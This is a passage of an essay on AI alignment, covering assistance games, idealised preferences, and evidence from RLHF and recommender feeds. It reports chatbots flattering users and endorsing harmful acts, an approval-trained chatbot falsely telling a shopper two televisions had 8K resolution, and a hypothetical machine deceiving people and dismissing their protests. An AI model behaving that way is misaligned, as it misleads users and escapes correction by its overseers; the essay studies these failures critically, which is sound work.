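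Biechy and colleagues go further and let the machine interfere. Their method detects confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad news more heavily the surer she already is. The machine makes an option fail repeatedly to see whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user would, or keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two types fairly reliably, and a gentler version that let users choose freely took 27 rounds. The test can miss a bias that does not depend on what the person believes. Biechy and colleagues also say that machines should never fabricate outcomes for real people, and that 16 failures in a row would leave users badly frustrated, distrustful of the machine or unwilling to keep using it. A manager's assistant could still use real bad news, such as a falling water level, but if she kept pumping, her behaviour would not show whether she disbelieved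 the figures or did not mind them.

### Good predictions from a wrong model

Steinhardt and Evans argue that a machine can predict people well without understanding them. In their example, a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. The theory that she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts her behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. The theory that she is working towards a goal could be right on all 100, but it will score worse if it contains a few small errors about how she plans. A system trained to predict behaviour may therefore settle on the false theory, and would then keep giving her boring tasks even after a short cut to the goal appeared.

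Missing information causes similar mistakes. If someone walks to a cafe without knowing it is closed, a machine that assumes she knew will infer that she wanted a walk.

Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, who has smoked for years and would continue even if a fully effective treatment were available. Perhaps he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts what he will do in any situation one could devise, yet Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant should not keep offering him cigarettes. They base this on what people know about addiction, and doubt that this knowledge is easy to turn into formal assumptions. Some writers suggest relying on the choices Bob would make after careful reflection, which replaces his actual preferences with idealised ones.

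### Which of the manager's mistakes would show

Occasional slips are the easy case. If the manager sometimes approves a bad plan at the end of a long day, her other decisions will outweigh these mistakes, and noisy rationality is a good enough model.

To recognise a factual error, the assistant needs a model of the human that includes beliefs, and usually some evidence besides the choices themselves. Until the manager has seen the well data, we would expect her to sign whether she is ignorant or indifferent. Suppose the assistant shows her the data, and an ignorant manager would then stop with probability 0.8 and an indifferent one with probability 0.05. Starting from even odds, if she stops, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of ignorance. If she carries on, they become nearly 5 to 1 in favour of indifference, although she may only have misread the graph. It would be simpler to ask her what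 she thinks happens to the aquifer in winter. Most people can report a belief of this kind quite accurately and have little reason to lie about it.

When someone is short-sighted, their behaviour can show that something is wrong without showing what would be right. If a manager sets a pumping limit every January and lifts it every July, she plainly has two conflicting wishes. To conclude that the January wish is the real one, the assistant needs evidence that she regrets lifting the limit, her own view that lifting it is a weakness, or an assumption from its designers. The case of the manager who leaves the hydrologist's report unopened is harder still, because whatever keeps her from reading it may also affect what she says about it.

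The indifferent manager makes no error of choice, so her behaviour reflects her preferences and the assistant has nothing to correct. Its designers could keep it from concluding that she does not care about the villages by assuming that every rational person cares about her neighbours, and treating any sign of indifference as a bias. The assistant would then infer that she really wants the villages to have water, and nothing she did could prove it wrong. But that inference would come from the designers' moral views, hidden in a theory of how she thinks.

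## Would learning what people would want on reflection solve the problem?

Bob would go on smoking in any situation an observer could set up, but he might want to stop if he thought honestly about the risks. Many philosophers think that what he would want on reflection is what matters, and their view suggests a way to repair Russell's design. The machine could be uncertain about its principal's idealised preferences and treat what she wants now as evidence about them.

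The mathematics hardly changes. The unknown θ now stands for the reward function the human would have if she knew the facts and had thought carefully. Inverse reward design infers what a designer wants from what she wrote, and this approach goes one step further by inferring what she would want on reflection.

Learning what the manager would want on reflection removes the first premise of the inheritance argument. The machine no longer succeeds by scoring well on her actual reward function, so it can understand exactly what she wants today and still have a reason not to do it. How much this protects against depends on what reflection involves and whether it would change her mind.

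### What each version idealises

The idea owes a good deal to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples of how what people actually want can differ from what would benefit them. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would make her unhappy. Someone else would love pineapple but doesn't want it because they have never tasted it.

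John Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy Russell follows, distinguished in a 1977 essay between a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, and her "true" ones. The true ones are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi then excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, from his calculation of the social good, so he evidently did not expect information and careful reasoning to remove them.

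In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by whether it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton refined this idea in 1986 by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. For example, someone who knows every word has no use for a dictionary, but she would want her less informed self to own one. Philosophers call these theories *full-information accounts*, and Russell's example of the two films of a life closely resembles them. Such accounts usually concern what is good for the person herself, which may leave out much that matters to her neighbours.

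Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. Under his 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, an AI would work towards what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

Stuart Armstrong's proposal idealises much less. A machine would collect the partial preferences he thinks people have, settle conflicts between them using the person's views about her own preferences, and combine the results into one utility function. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an early post in this line of work, shows why settling the conflicts can take several levels. Most people would like their choice between two options not to depend on a third that they don't choose. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake will switch to a smaller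 one if someone removes the largest. She would defend her manners against the general rule, and the machine should let her. The post's goal is only a result adequate for human survival and flourishing, and it proposes that the machine stay close to people's most strongly held views about their own preferences.

In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, set out a scale of possible targets for alignment. A machine could follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests, or moral values. The basic assistance game aims at actual preferences, which are near the middle of the scale. Harsanyi's true preferences are one step up, and Brandt and Railton also offer their versions of informed preferences as accounts of a person's interests. Coherent extrapolated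 volition is an attempt to reach moral values through what everyone would want on reflection. Armstrong starts from actual preferences and moves up the scale only as far as people's own views about those preferences support.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

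### What reflection would do for the water manager

If the manager wrongly believes that the winter rains refill the aquifer, learning what she would want on reflection protects the wells just as the film test would, because it gives her assistant a reason to hold back even if she never reads its warning.

Much the same goes for the manager who leaves the hydrologist's report unopened, since her informed self would have read it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks whether a person's idealised self should have to learn everything, even if the person has little interest in the truth and would arrange her life to keep it out. It seems obvious that the manager's idealised self should, but largely because other people need the water. Judged by her own preferences alone, the answer might be no.

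If the manager knows about the villages and does not care, the answer depends on whether reflection would make her care. It might, as in Carlsmith's example of a man who is about to spend 10,000 dollars on a grand piano, although he knows the money would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. He would give it away if he imagined those lives more vividly. The manager may likewise know the villages only as a line in a table, and a week of carrying water with the people who live there might change her mind. But she might also spend the week there, fully understand what the plan will do to them, and still sign it.

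On the earlier figures, warning managers and then deferring to them beats dropping the plan only if more than 60 per cent of them are uninformed rather than indifferent. The threshold is the same here, but managers whom reflection would win over also count towards it. If 40 per cent are uninformed and the rest are indifferent, the expected result is −0.6. It rises to 0 if reflection would win over a third of the indifferent managers, and to +1.2 if it would win over all of them.

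Coherent extrapolated volition would probably protect the villages whatever the manager concluded, because it considers what all of humanity would want, including the villagers. But that protection comes from counting everyone, as Russell already proposes, and the villagers would object to losing their water even without further reflection.

### A villain who has thought it through

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants other people to suffer. He knows all the facts, his aims are consistent, and further thought would not change them. If a machine should do what the person it serves would want on reflection, then a machine serving this Caligula should help him torture people.

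Sharon Street, who defends a view on which a person's reasons depend on her own evaluative outlook, accepts that such a character would have reason to pursue his aims. She replies that he is far stranger than he first appears. Real tyrants are vain and frightened, have favourites, and believe a good deal of nonsense, so they have many flaws that reflection might correct. Someone with none of these flaws would be more like an alien than like any cruel person we have met, and our intuitions about him may be unreliable. A commenter on the blog exapologist (2013) notes that Street also asks us to set aside our linguistic intuitions. It sounds wrong to say that Caligula has a "reason" to torture people, but that may have more to do with how we use the word than with Caligula himself.

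Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to this family of views, points out that we can define our terms so that "Caligula should not torture people" is true when we say it, but he doesn't think this changes the basic picture. It matters even less for a machine, because how we define our terms doesn't affect what the machine does.

Street's answer is also less reassuring about the water manager, because she has no alien passion for cruelty. She is just indifferent to strangers, and most people are indifferent to somebody. A better defence is that hardly anyone is *consistently* indifferent. The manager would probably be outraged if a district upstream drained her own wells, and reflection would bring out the conflict between that outrage and her plan. But she could resolve the conflict either by starting to care about the villages or by deciding that the district upstream is entitled to whatever it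 can pump.

### One judge for many lives

Full-information accounts need someone who can compare all the lives a person might lead. Sobel argued in a 1994 paper that no such judge is possible. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which summarizes that paper and the replies to it, describes the two candidates for the role. A *serial* judge lives through the lives one after another and remembers them all, while an *amnesiac* judge forgets each life before starting the next.

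The serial judge remembers earlier lives, which makes some later experiences impossible. In Sobel's example, someone who has already lived through many possible first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. The amnesiac judge begins each life without memories of the others, but her verdicts may differ from one period to the next, and then somebody has to say which is correct. Murphy (1999) quotes the general point behind both difficulties, that the limitations these accounts remove play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things.

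Rosati (1995) asks whether we can evaluate our options except from within the lives they would lead to. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates the problem by contrasting a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach keeps the same tastes whichever she eats, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either.

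Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the argument applies only to an adviser who knows everything. An account that asks what a person would want if she knew everything *she* was capable of knowing might escape it. Gwern similarly replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, a standard that no person or machine following any ethical theory can meet. A reader of the summary adds that some pairs of lives may be incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

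These replies are good enough for factual errors. The manager can learn that the wells will run dry from a modest amount of information, without living a thousand lives. The replies help less with errors of ends, because the choice between becoming someone who cares about the villages and remaining someone who doesn't closely resembles Rosati's example.

Rosati also objects that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. To understand fully what thirst is like for the villagers, the manager's adviser has to be able to feel for them. If the manager herself lacks that ability, she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would want it.

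So a designer can make reflection much more likely to cure indifference by treating empathy as part of full information. But the resulting wish may no longer be the manager's in any sense she would recognise. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers a similar argument from Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the manager would like to be a decent neighbour, even if she seldom acts like one, an empathetic adviser does speak for part of her. If she has no such ideal, this answer gives no reason to think the adviser speaks for her.

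### Different ways of reflecting

Even if an ideal judge is possible, there may be many, and they may disagree. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which would take a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons the ordinary Joe can't follow, and warns him that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may simply have become someone else. If idealised wishes are what make things valuable, there is no separate fact about value that could settle which.

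His more ordinary example is a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She considers this brainwashing, though after reading the book she would call it a revelation. Whoever designs the process of reflection has to decide whether she reads it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick a procedure for reflection. The first is to look for one that is best for everybody, and the obvious candidate is giving people full information. But facts alone don't determine how a person should settle a conflict between two things she values, or in what order she should learn the facts. The second is to use the procedure she already favours. But she may be torn about that too, and it is unclear why her opinions about reflection should take priority over all her other wishes. (Armstrong's approach faces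 the same question, since it relies on people's preferences about their preferences.) The third is to use the procedure she would favour after reflecting, which is circular, since a process that turned her into a fanatic would probably also lead her to approve of it.

The best answer is that the procedures for working out what people would want on reflection may largely agree. Carlsmith's idealised selves disagree about much, but it would be very surprising if many of them wanted to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that brick-eating would be a mistake for him. Similarly, almost every reasonable procedure would lead the ignorant manager to reject a plan that destroys the harvests she is trying to increase.

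Agreement is much less likely on how much the manager should care about strangers. Suppose one procedure sends her to the villages before she studies the district's accounts, and leaves her with a caring factor of 0.5. Using the earlier figures, the plan is then worth −3 to her. Another procedure starts with the accounts and leaves her as indifferent as before, so the plan is worth +4. An assistant that gives the village-first procedure a weight of q values the plan at 4 − 7q, and will run the pumps if q is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The assistant can't learn what q should be from anything the manager does, because both procedures start with her as she is now.

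Carlsmith concludes that we should treat our idealised selves as advisers, and that each of us has to choose which of them to listen to. This is an attractive way to think about one's own life. An assistant could follow it by describing to the manager what several idealised versions of herself might say about the plan. But the manager as she is now would still make the decision, and if she is indifferent, she can pick the adviser who likes the plan.

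### Whether there is a rational self underneath

Talk of what someone "really" wants suggests that beneath their mistakes there is a sensible person with settled preferences. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this picture in 2016. They found it in much of behavioural economics, where researchers try to purify people's preferences by removing the effects of bias.

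Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. He may have no preference between them that is independent of the layout. Even with perfect memory, attention, reasoning and self-control, he might still find the cake more appealing when it is right in front of him, and he wouldn't be making any mistake of logic or fact. Correcting his errors therefore may not reveal which one he truly prefers.

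*Constructive Alignment* gathers evidence for the same conclusion. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. They express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or name a price. After a difficult choice, they tend to value what they chose more than they did before, especially if they had no strong preference at first. Asking people what they would want on reflection, even carefully, may therefore create the preference it is meant to discover.

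Defenders of idealisation can accept all this. They need not claim that the reflective wish existed all along. On Carlsmith's account of the view, idealisation creates a standard out of a muddle of wishes and habits. Some wishes also depend little on how the options are presented. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Once he knows it is petrol, he won't want to drink it, however it is described.

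The ignorant manager is in much the same position as that man, but the indifferent manager may be closer to the customer in the cafeteria. She might reject a plan described as one that "takes water from eleven villages" and approve the same plan described as one that "secures the district's harvest". If so, there may be no fact about what she would want on reflection until somebody chooses how to word the question.

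### Why idealise at all?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) challenges the whole approach with the example of a watch. We change a weak battery because there is a correct time independent of the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and we would lose this reason for changing the battery. According to the theories Enoch criticises, a person's wishes make things good for her, so it is hard to see why anyone who holds such a theory should want to improve that person's wishes first.

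Enoch suspects that theorists appeal to idealised wishes because actual wishes lead to absurd results, and idealised ones fit better with what everyone already believes is good. He considers this ad hoc. He allows that theorists who openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value have a better defence, and Sobel points out that many of the leading theorists have done this.

Sobel's main reply is that idealisation does track something independent, which is the ordinary facts about what each option would be like. He compares it to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The tester has her clear her palate between flavours, varies the order, and makes sure she is equally hungry each time. These steps improve her information about the flavours, and nobody needs to know beforehand which one she ought to prefer. A wish that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, not a wish for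 the thing itself. The ignorant manager wants a plan that produces large harvests and leaves the aquifer full, and the plan on her desk would not do both.

This seems right, although Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Another response, *Normative Reasons*, uses an analogy with colour. Even if being yellow is a matter of how things look to us, some conditions can still be better than others for judging whether a thing is yellow.

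Sobel's reply also limits how designers can idealise the manager. It justifies giving her facts and a vivid sense of what those facts are like, but not making her kinder, calmer or more impartial, unless she needs those qualities to understand her options. Carlsmith asks why what someone wants when calm should count for more than what they want when worked up, and the facts don't settle that question. Designers who add kindness because they want the manager to spare the villages have already decided what the right answer is, and are shaping the idealisation to produce it.

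### Who chooses the procedure, and on what evidence

A machine that aims at idealised preferences still has to learn about them from real people. The work on biased choices shows that people's behaviour is uncertain evidence even of what they want now. It is weaker evidence of what they would want on reflection, because those preferences affect behaviour only indirectly.

Suppose the assistant initially thinks the manager is equally likely to care about the villages or to be indifferent to them. It also believes that 95 per cent of people who care now would still care on reflection, and that 40 per cent of people who are indifferent would come to care. It therefore starts with a 67.5 per cent probability that she would care on reflection. After several seasons, it becomes 99 per cent certain that she is indifferent now.

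| | At the start | After several seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she cares now | 50% | 1% |
| Probability that she would care on reflection | 67.5% | about 41% |

The evidence has shifted the odds on her present wish by a factor of 99, but those on her reflective wish by only about 3. If the assistant watched her forever, the probability it assigns to her reflective wish would settle at 40 per cent.

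This has some merit, since an assistant that stays uncertain still has a reason to leave water in the ground. But the result depends mostly on the 40 per cent, which came from the designers or from data about other people, not from watching her. No later observation of her ordinary choices will correct it. If the designers had written 5 per cent, the assistant would have become almost certain that she could not be persuaded.

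One could try to estimate what people would want if fully informed by giving them good information and time to think, then asking them again. Trials of considered feedback do this on a small scale, but they show what people say after an hour or a week, which falls short of full information. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, worries that it could take lifetimes to learn enough, and that a person's verdict may keep changing as they learn more. A machine would have to extrapolate from a week of reflection to lifetimes of it, and nobody could check the result, because the fully informed version of the person would never exist to confirm it.

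An error in this extrapolation could also be hard to tell from wisdom. *Position* objects to coherent extrapolated volition because its final test is still what people would want. A machine that followed it would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approves of some well-meant deception. If those people protested, the machine could assume they did so only because they hadn't thought about it for long enough.

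Someone therefore has to decide how long the imagined reflection lasts, what the person learns and in what order, and which changes count as insight and which as damage. In the manager's case, these decisions determine whether the pumps run. The company that sells the assistant, the manager's employer, or a regulator could make them. The farmers and the villagers would each have good reason to want to make them too.

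## What has happened when systems were trained on people's choices and approval?

Companies already train AI systems on what people choose and what they say they like. Most chatbot makers rely heavily on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues observe in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that such methods don't favor any particular system of values, so the assistant learns whatever people reward. Social media feeds work similarly, with clicks and replies in place of ratings.

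These systems are not assistance games, because the reward model supplies a single score that the assistant treats as the objective. This is the standard model with a learned objective in place of a written one. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues point out in *AssistanceZero* (2025), RLHF does not encourage an assistant to stay unsure of its user's goals, so the assistant has little reason to ask questions. The failures of these systems can help show whether machines that learn from people's choices also pick up people's errors, as the inheritance argument predicts, but they can't settle whether Russell's full design would work.

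A chatbot that flatters people may have correctly learned that they want flattery, or it may have learned from ratings that don't reflect what they want. The second would be a specification error, which a machine might be able to correct if it treated ratings only as evidence of what people want.

### A builder who cannot be wrong

Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, came closest to testing an assistance game with real people. Their game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that her assistant can't see. Each correct step by either player earns a point for both, and each wrong step loses one. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

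The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the builder will do next. It searches through possible sequences of moves before it acts, as a chess program does. An assistant trained with a more common method failed at this task. It learned early that most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and it stopped building almost entirely.

The assistant also needed a model of human behavior, and the researchers compared eight. The models that assumed builders were nearly rational predicted real players badly, built much faster than people do, and produced the least helpful assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of real players. This supports the earlier doubts about noisy rationality, although the builders in this game were slow or clumsy but had no false beliefs about the house.

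In simulations, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper as in the first stage of RLHF, built about 3 per cent. The researchers then asked 16 people to build a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the participants gave the new assistant 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed that when someone corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way.

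This result is small but encouraging support for the claim that objective uncertainty protects against misunderstanding. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with full RLHF, which they found hard to apply to the game. The main limitation is that the blueprint defines success, so the builder can misplace a block but can't want the wrong house. If the blueprint left out the door, a perfect assistant would help her build a house with no way out. The game also has no neighbours whose land the house could take up, so the study tests neither kind of principal error.

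Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could train language models. A simulated user would have a task, the assistant would have to discover it through conversation, and another model would judge the result. In a version for programmers, the judge could run tests that the user can't see, giving the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user had missed. That would help a user who wrongly believes that her program works, but it would not protect customers from a program that passes every test and overcharges them as the user intended.

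### Being told that you are right

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them too readily, is probably the best-known fault that researchers blame on training for approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured it in 11 chatbots in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). On average, the chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. When users described plainly harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work, the chatbots approved in 47 per cent of the responses that took a side. The chatbots were from GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may behave differently.

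Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how flattery affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person the forum had blamed in a dispute, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or critical.

Compared with criticism, flattery made people feel 25 per cent more in the right about their own conflict and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or put things right. In the imagined disputes, people felt 43 to 62 per cent more in the right and were 21 to 28 per cent less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, against 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. Yet across the three experiments,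 people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

If the people who rate responses during training have the same tastes as Cheng and colleagues' participants, RLHF will reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, but they did not train a chatbot on their participants' ratings to find out. Their comparison has no neutral condition, because people tended to take neutral replies as support. In the third experiment, nobody heard the other side of the story, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

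The experiments can't show which kind of error this is, because both kinds lead people to rate the flattering chatbot highly. Participants often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they wanted honest advice and thought they were getting it, they made a factual error about the advice, and their high ratings misstated their wishes. A system that learned from those ratings would inherit a specification error. But some participants may have wanted someone to take their side, and not have cared whether the other person had a point. Their ratings would then be accurate, and the error would be one of ends.

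There is some survey evidence that people want AI systems to be truthful. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed written descriptions of how an AI system should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of the answers, and every other value came up in fewer than a quarter. Kazeev and Phan argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) that what people approve of in the moment differs from the honesty they say they want.

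Still, people give up nothing by asking for honesty in a survey. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers, which averaged 40 words, as "top of mind" preferences. People also meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Someone might sincerely want honest advice in general and some flattery tonight, much as the water manager sets a pumping limit every January and lifts it every July.

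An assistant built on Russell's principles could do better than RLHF here if its model of people accounted for their weakness for praise. But its designers would first have to make the normative assumption that people really want honesty and that their taste for flattery is a bias.

### What people click on and what they ask for

Social media feeds learn from behaviour rather than from ratings, and researchers have compared what the feeds learn with what users say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter, which ranked posts by predicting user actions such as replying, reposting and lingering. In February 2023, they collected the ten posts Twitter ranked highest for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then answered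 questions about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The ranked posts expressed more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much posts in the plain feed differed from one another), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Overall, users liked the ranked posts very slightly better than the latest ones, but they wanted the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. Most of these effects are modest. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking kept people on the site for longer, so a system that treats time on the site as proof of what people want is making a specification error, at least about politics.

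Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's posts by whether the user had said they wanted more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. With the specification error removed, the remaining hostility looks more like an error of ends, because people seem quite willing to see their opponents abused. Some of them may believe the abuse is deserved, which could be a factual error instead. The re-sorting also had only about twenty posts per user to draw on, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side.

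In one variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties between posts that readers wanted equally by favoring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced attacks on opponents without giving readers more posts from their own side. Ties were common because readers could answer only yes, no or indifferent, and the posts chosen this way were ones readers said they wanted just as much. But the researchers, not the readers, decided that less hostility was better.

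A newer audit of the same site, now called X, found a similar gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with the users' own, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a repeat of the study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

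Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted what fitted their values, but they sometimes replied in order to argue, and the site has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a system takes an angry reply as a sign that someone wants more posts like that one, it will keep showing them posts that make them angry. It would be misreading what they want because its model of people is wrong. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement the researchers recorded, which would be about 65 replies, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

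Even well-meant efforts to change people's behaviour can distort what a system learns from that behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommendation system learned from how people responded, and the platform became more engaging long after the campaign had ended.

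All this counts as specification error only if the user is the principal. A company that sells advertising wants people to stay on its site, and it may want a feed that keeps them there by annoying them. If the company is the principal, the feed is doing what its principal wants, and the harm looks more like what Critch and Russell call willful indifference. Making the feed uncertain about the company's objective would then do little to help the people who read it.

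### Judging advice after seeing the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people give better ratings when they know how the advice would turn out. In ordinary RLHF, someone rates advice before anyone has acted on it, so her rating depends on what she expects to happen. Training can therefore reward the assistant for raising her expectations. *RLHS* instead simulates the outcome and shows it to the rater before she rates the advice. The simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told her, so the assistant gains nothing by lying about the outcome, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

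In their main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing among three products. The chatbot can see all the details, but the shopper can't. She has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers score the result as follows:

- If she buys nothing, the score is 0.
- If she buys something that does not meet her requirement, the score is −1.
- If she buys something suitable, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Paying 500 dollars when a suitable television costs 400 scores 0.8.

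During training, a larger language model played both the shopper and the rater. When it rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose steadily but the true score fell below zero. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but the chatbot told the shopper that two did. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one or other of the chatbots:

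| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after getting the advice, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so no amount of this feedback would have shown which one served them better. The chatbot caused the shoppers' mistake, which was a factual error, and training on their ratings then turned it into a specification error. So a machine may create its principal's false beliefs as well as inherit them.

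The same method could help the water manager. Her assistant's trainers could show her a simulation of the wells running dry in the sixth year and ask her to rate the pumping plan. Even if she had believed that the winter rains would refill the aquifer, she would now give the plan a low rating. But the simulation has to model the groundwater correctly. If it showed the rains refilling the aquifer, it would reinforce her mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages over a long time, as they do in an aquifer.

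The experiment didn't test for errors of ends, where people want the wrong thing, because the researchers assigned each shopper her requirement and scored only what happened to her. As with the film test, a manager who didn't care about the villages could see them run out of water and still give the plan five stars. Training with simulated outcomes also seems to reduce flattery only slightly so far. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, it moved the chatbot's score from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings moved it to 0.700.

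### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Some people knowingly choose one thing while wishing they would choose another. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained one system to predict the actual preferences and another to predict the ideal ones.

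In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and received a recommendation from the remaining ten. The system based on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest tips on personal finance, and the one based on actual preferences was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations differed. Apart from the first row, these are averages on seven-point scales:

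| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay about 19 per cent more per month for the system based on ideal preferences. So a system that learned only from clicks would make a specification error by giving people more of what they clicked on and less of what they thought was good for them. The idealisation is mild, since the researchers only asked people what they would ideally like to read.

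The benefit may be smaller on a real website, because everyone in the experiment had to read the recommended article, including those who had chosen not to. Suppose instead that 100 people see each recommendation, only those who choose the article read it, and a score of 1 for feeling better off means no benefit. The articles based on actual preferences would then produce 52 × 2.20, or about 114 points of benefit, and those based on ideal preferences 40 × 2.91, or about 116. (This assumes that willing readers benefit as much as the average participant, which seems fair, since the researchers found that people's choices made no difference to the main results.) On these figures, having fewer readers almost cancels out the greater benefit to each one. People may also say they are better off partly because they have just read something they think they ought to read.

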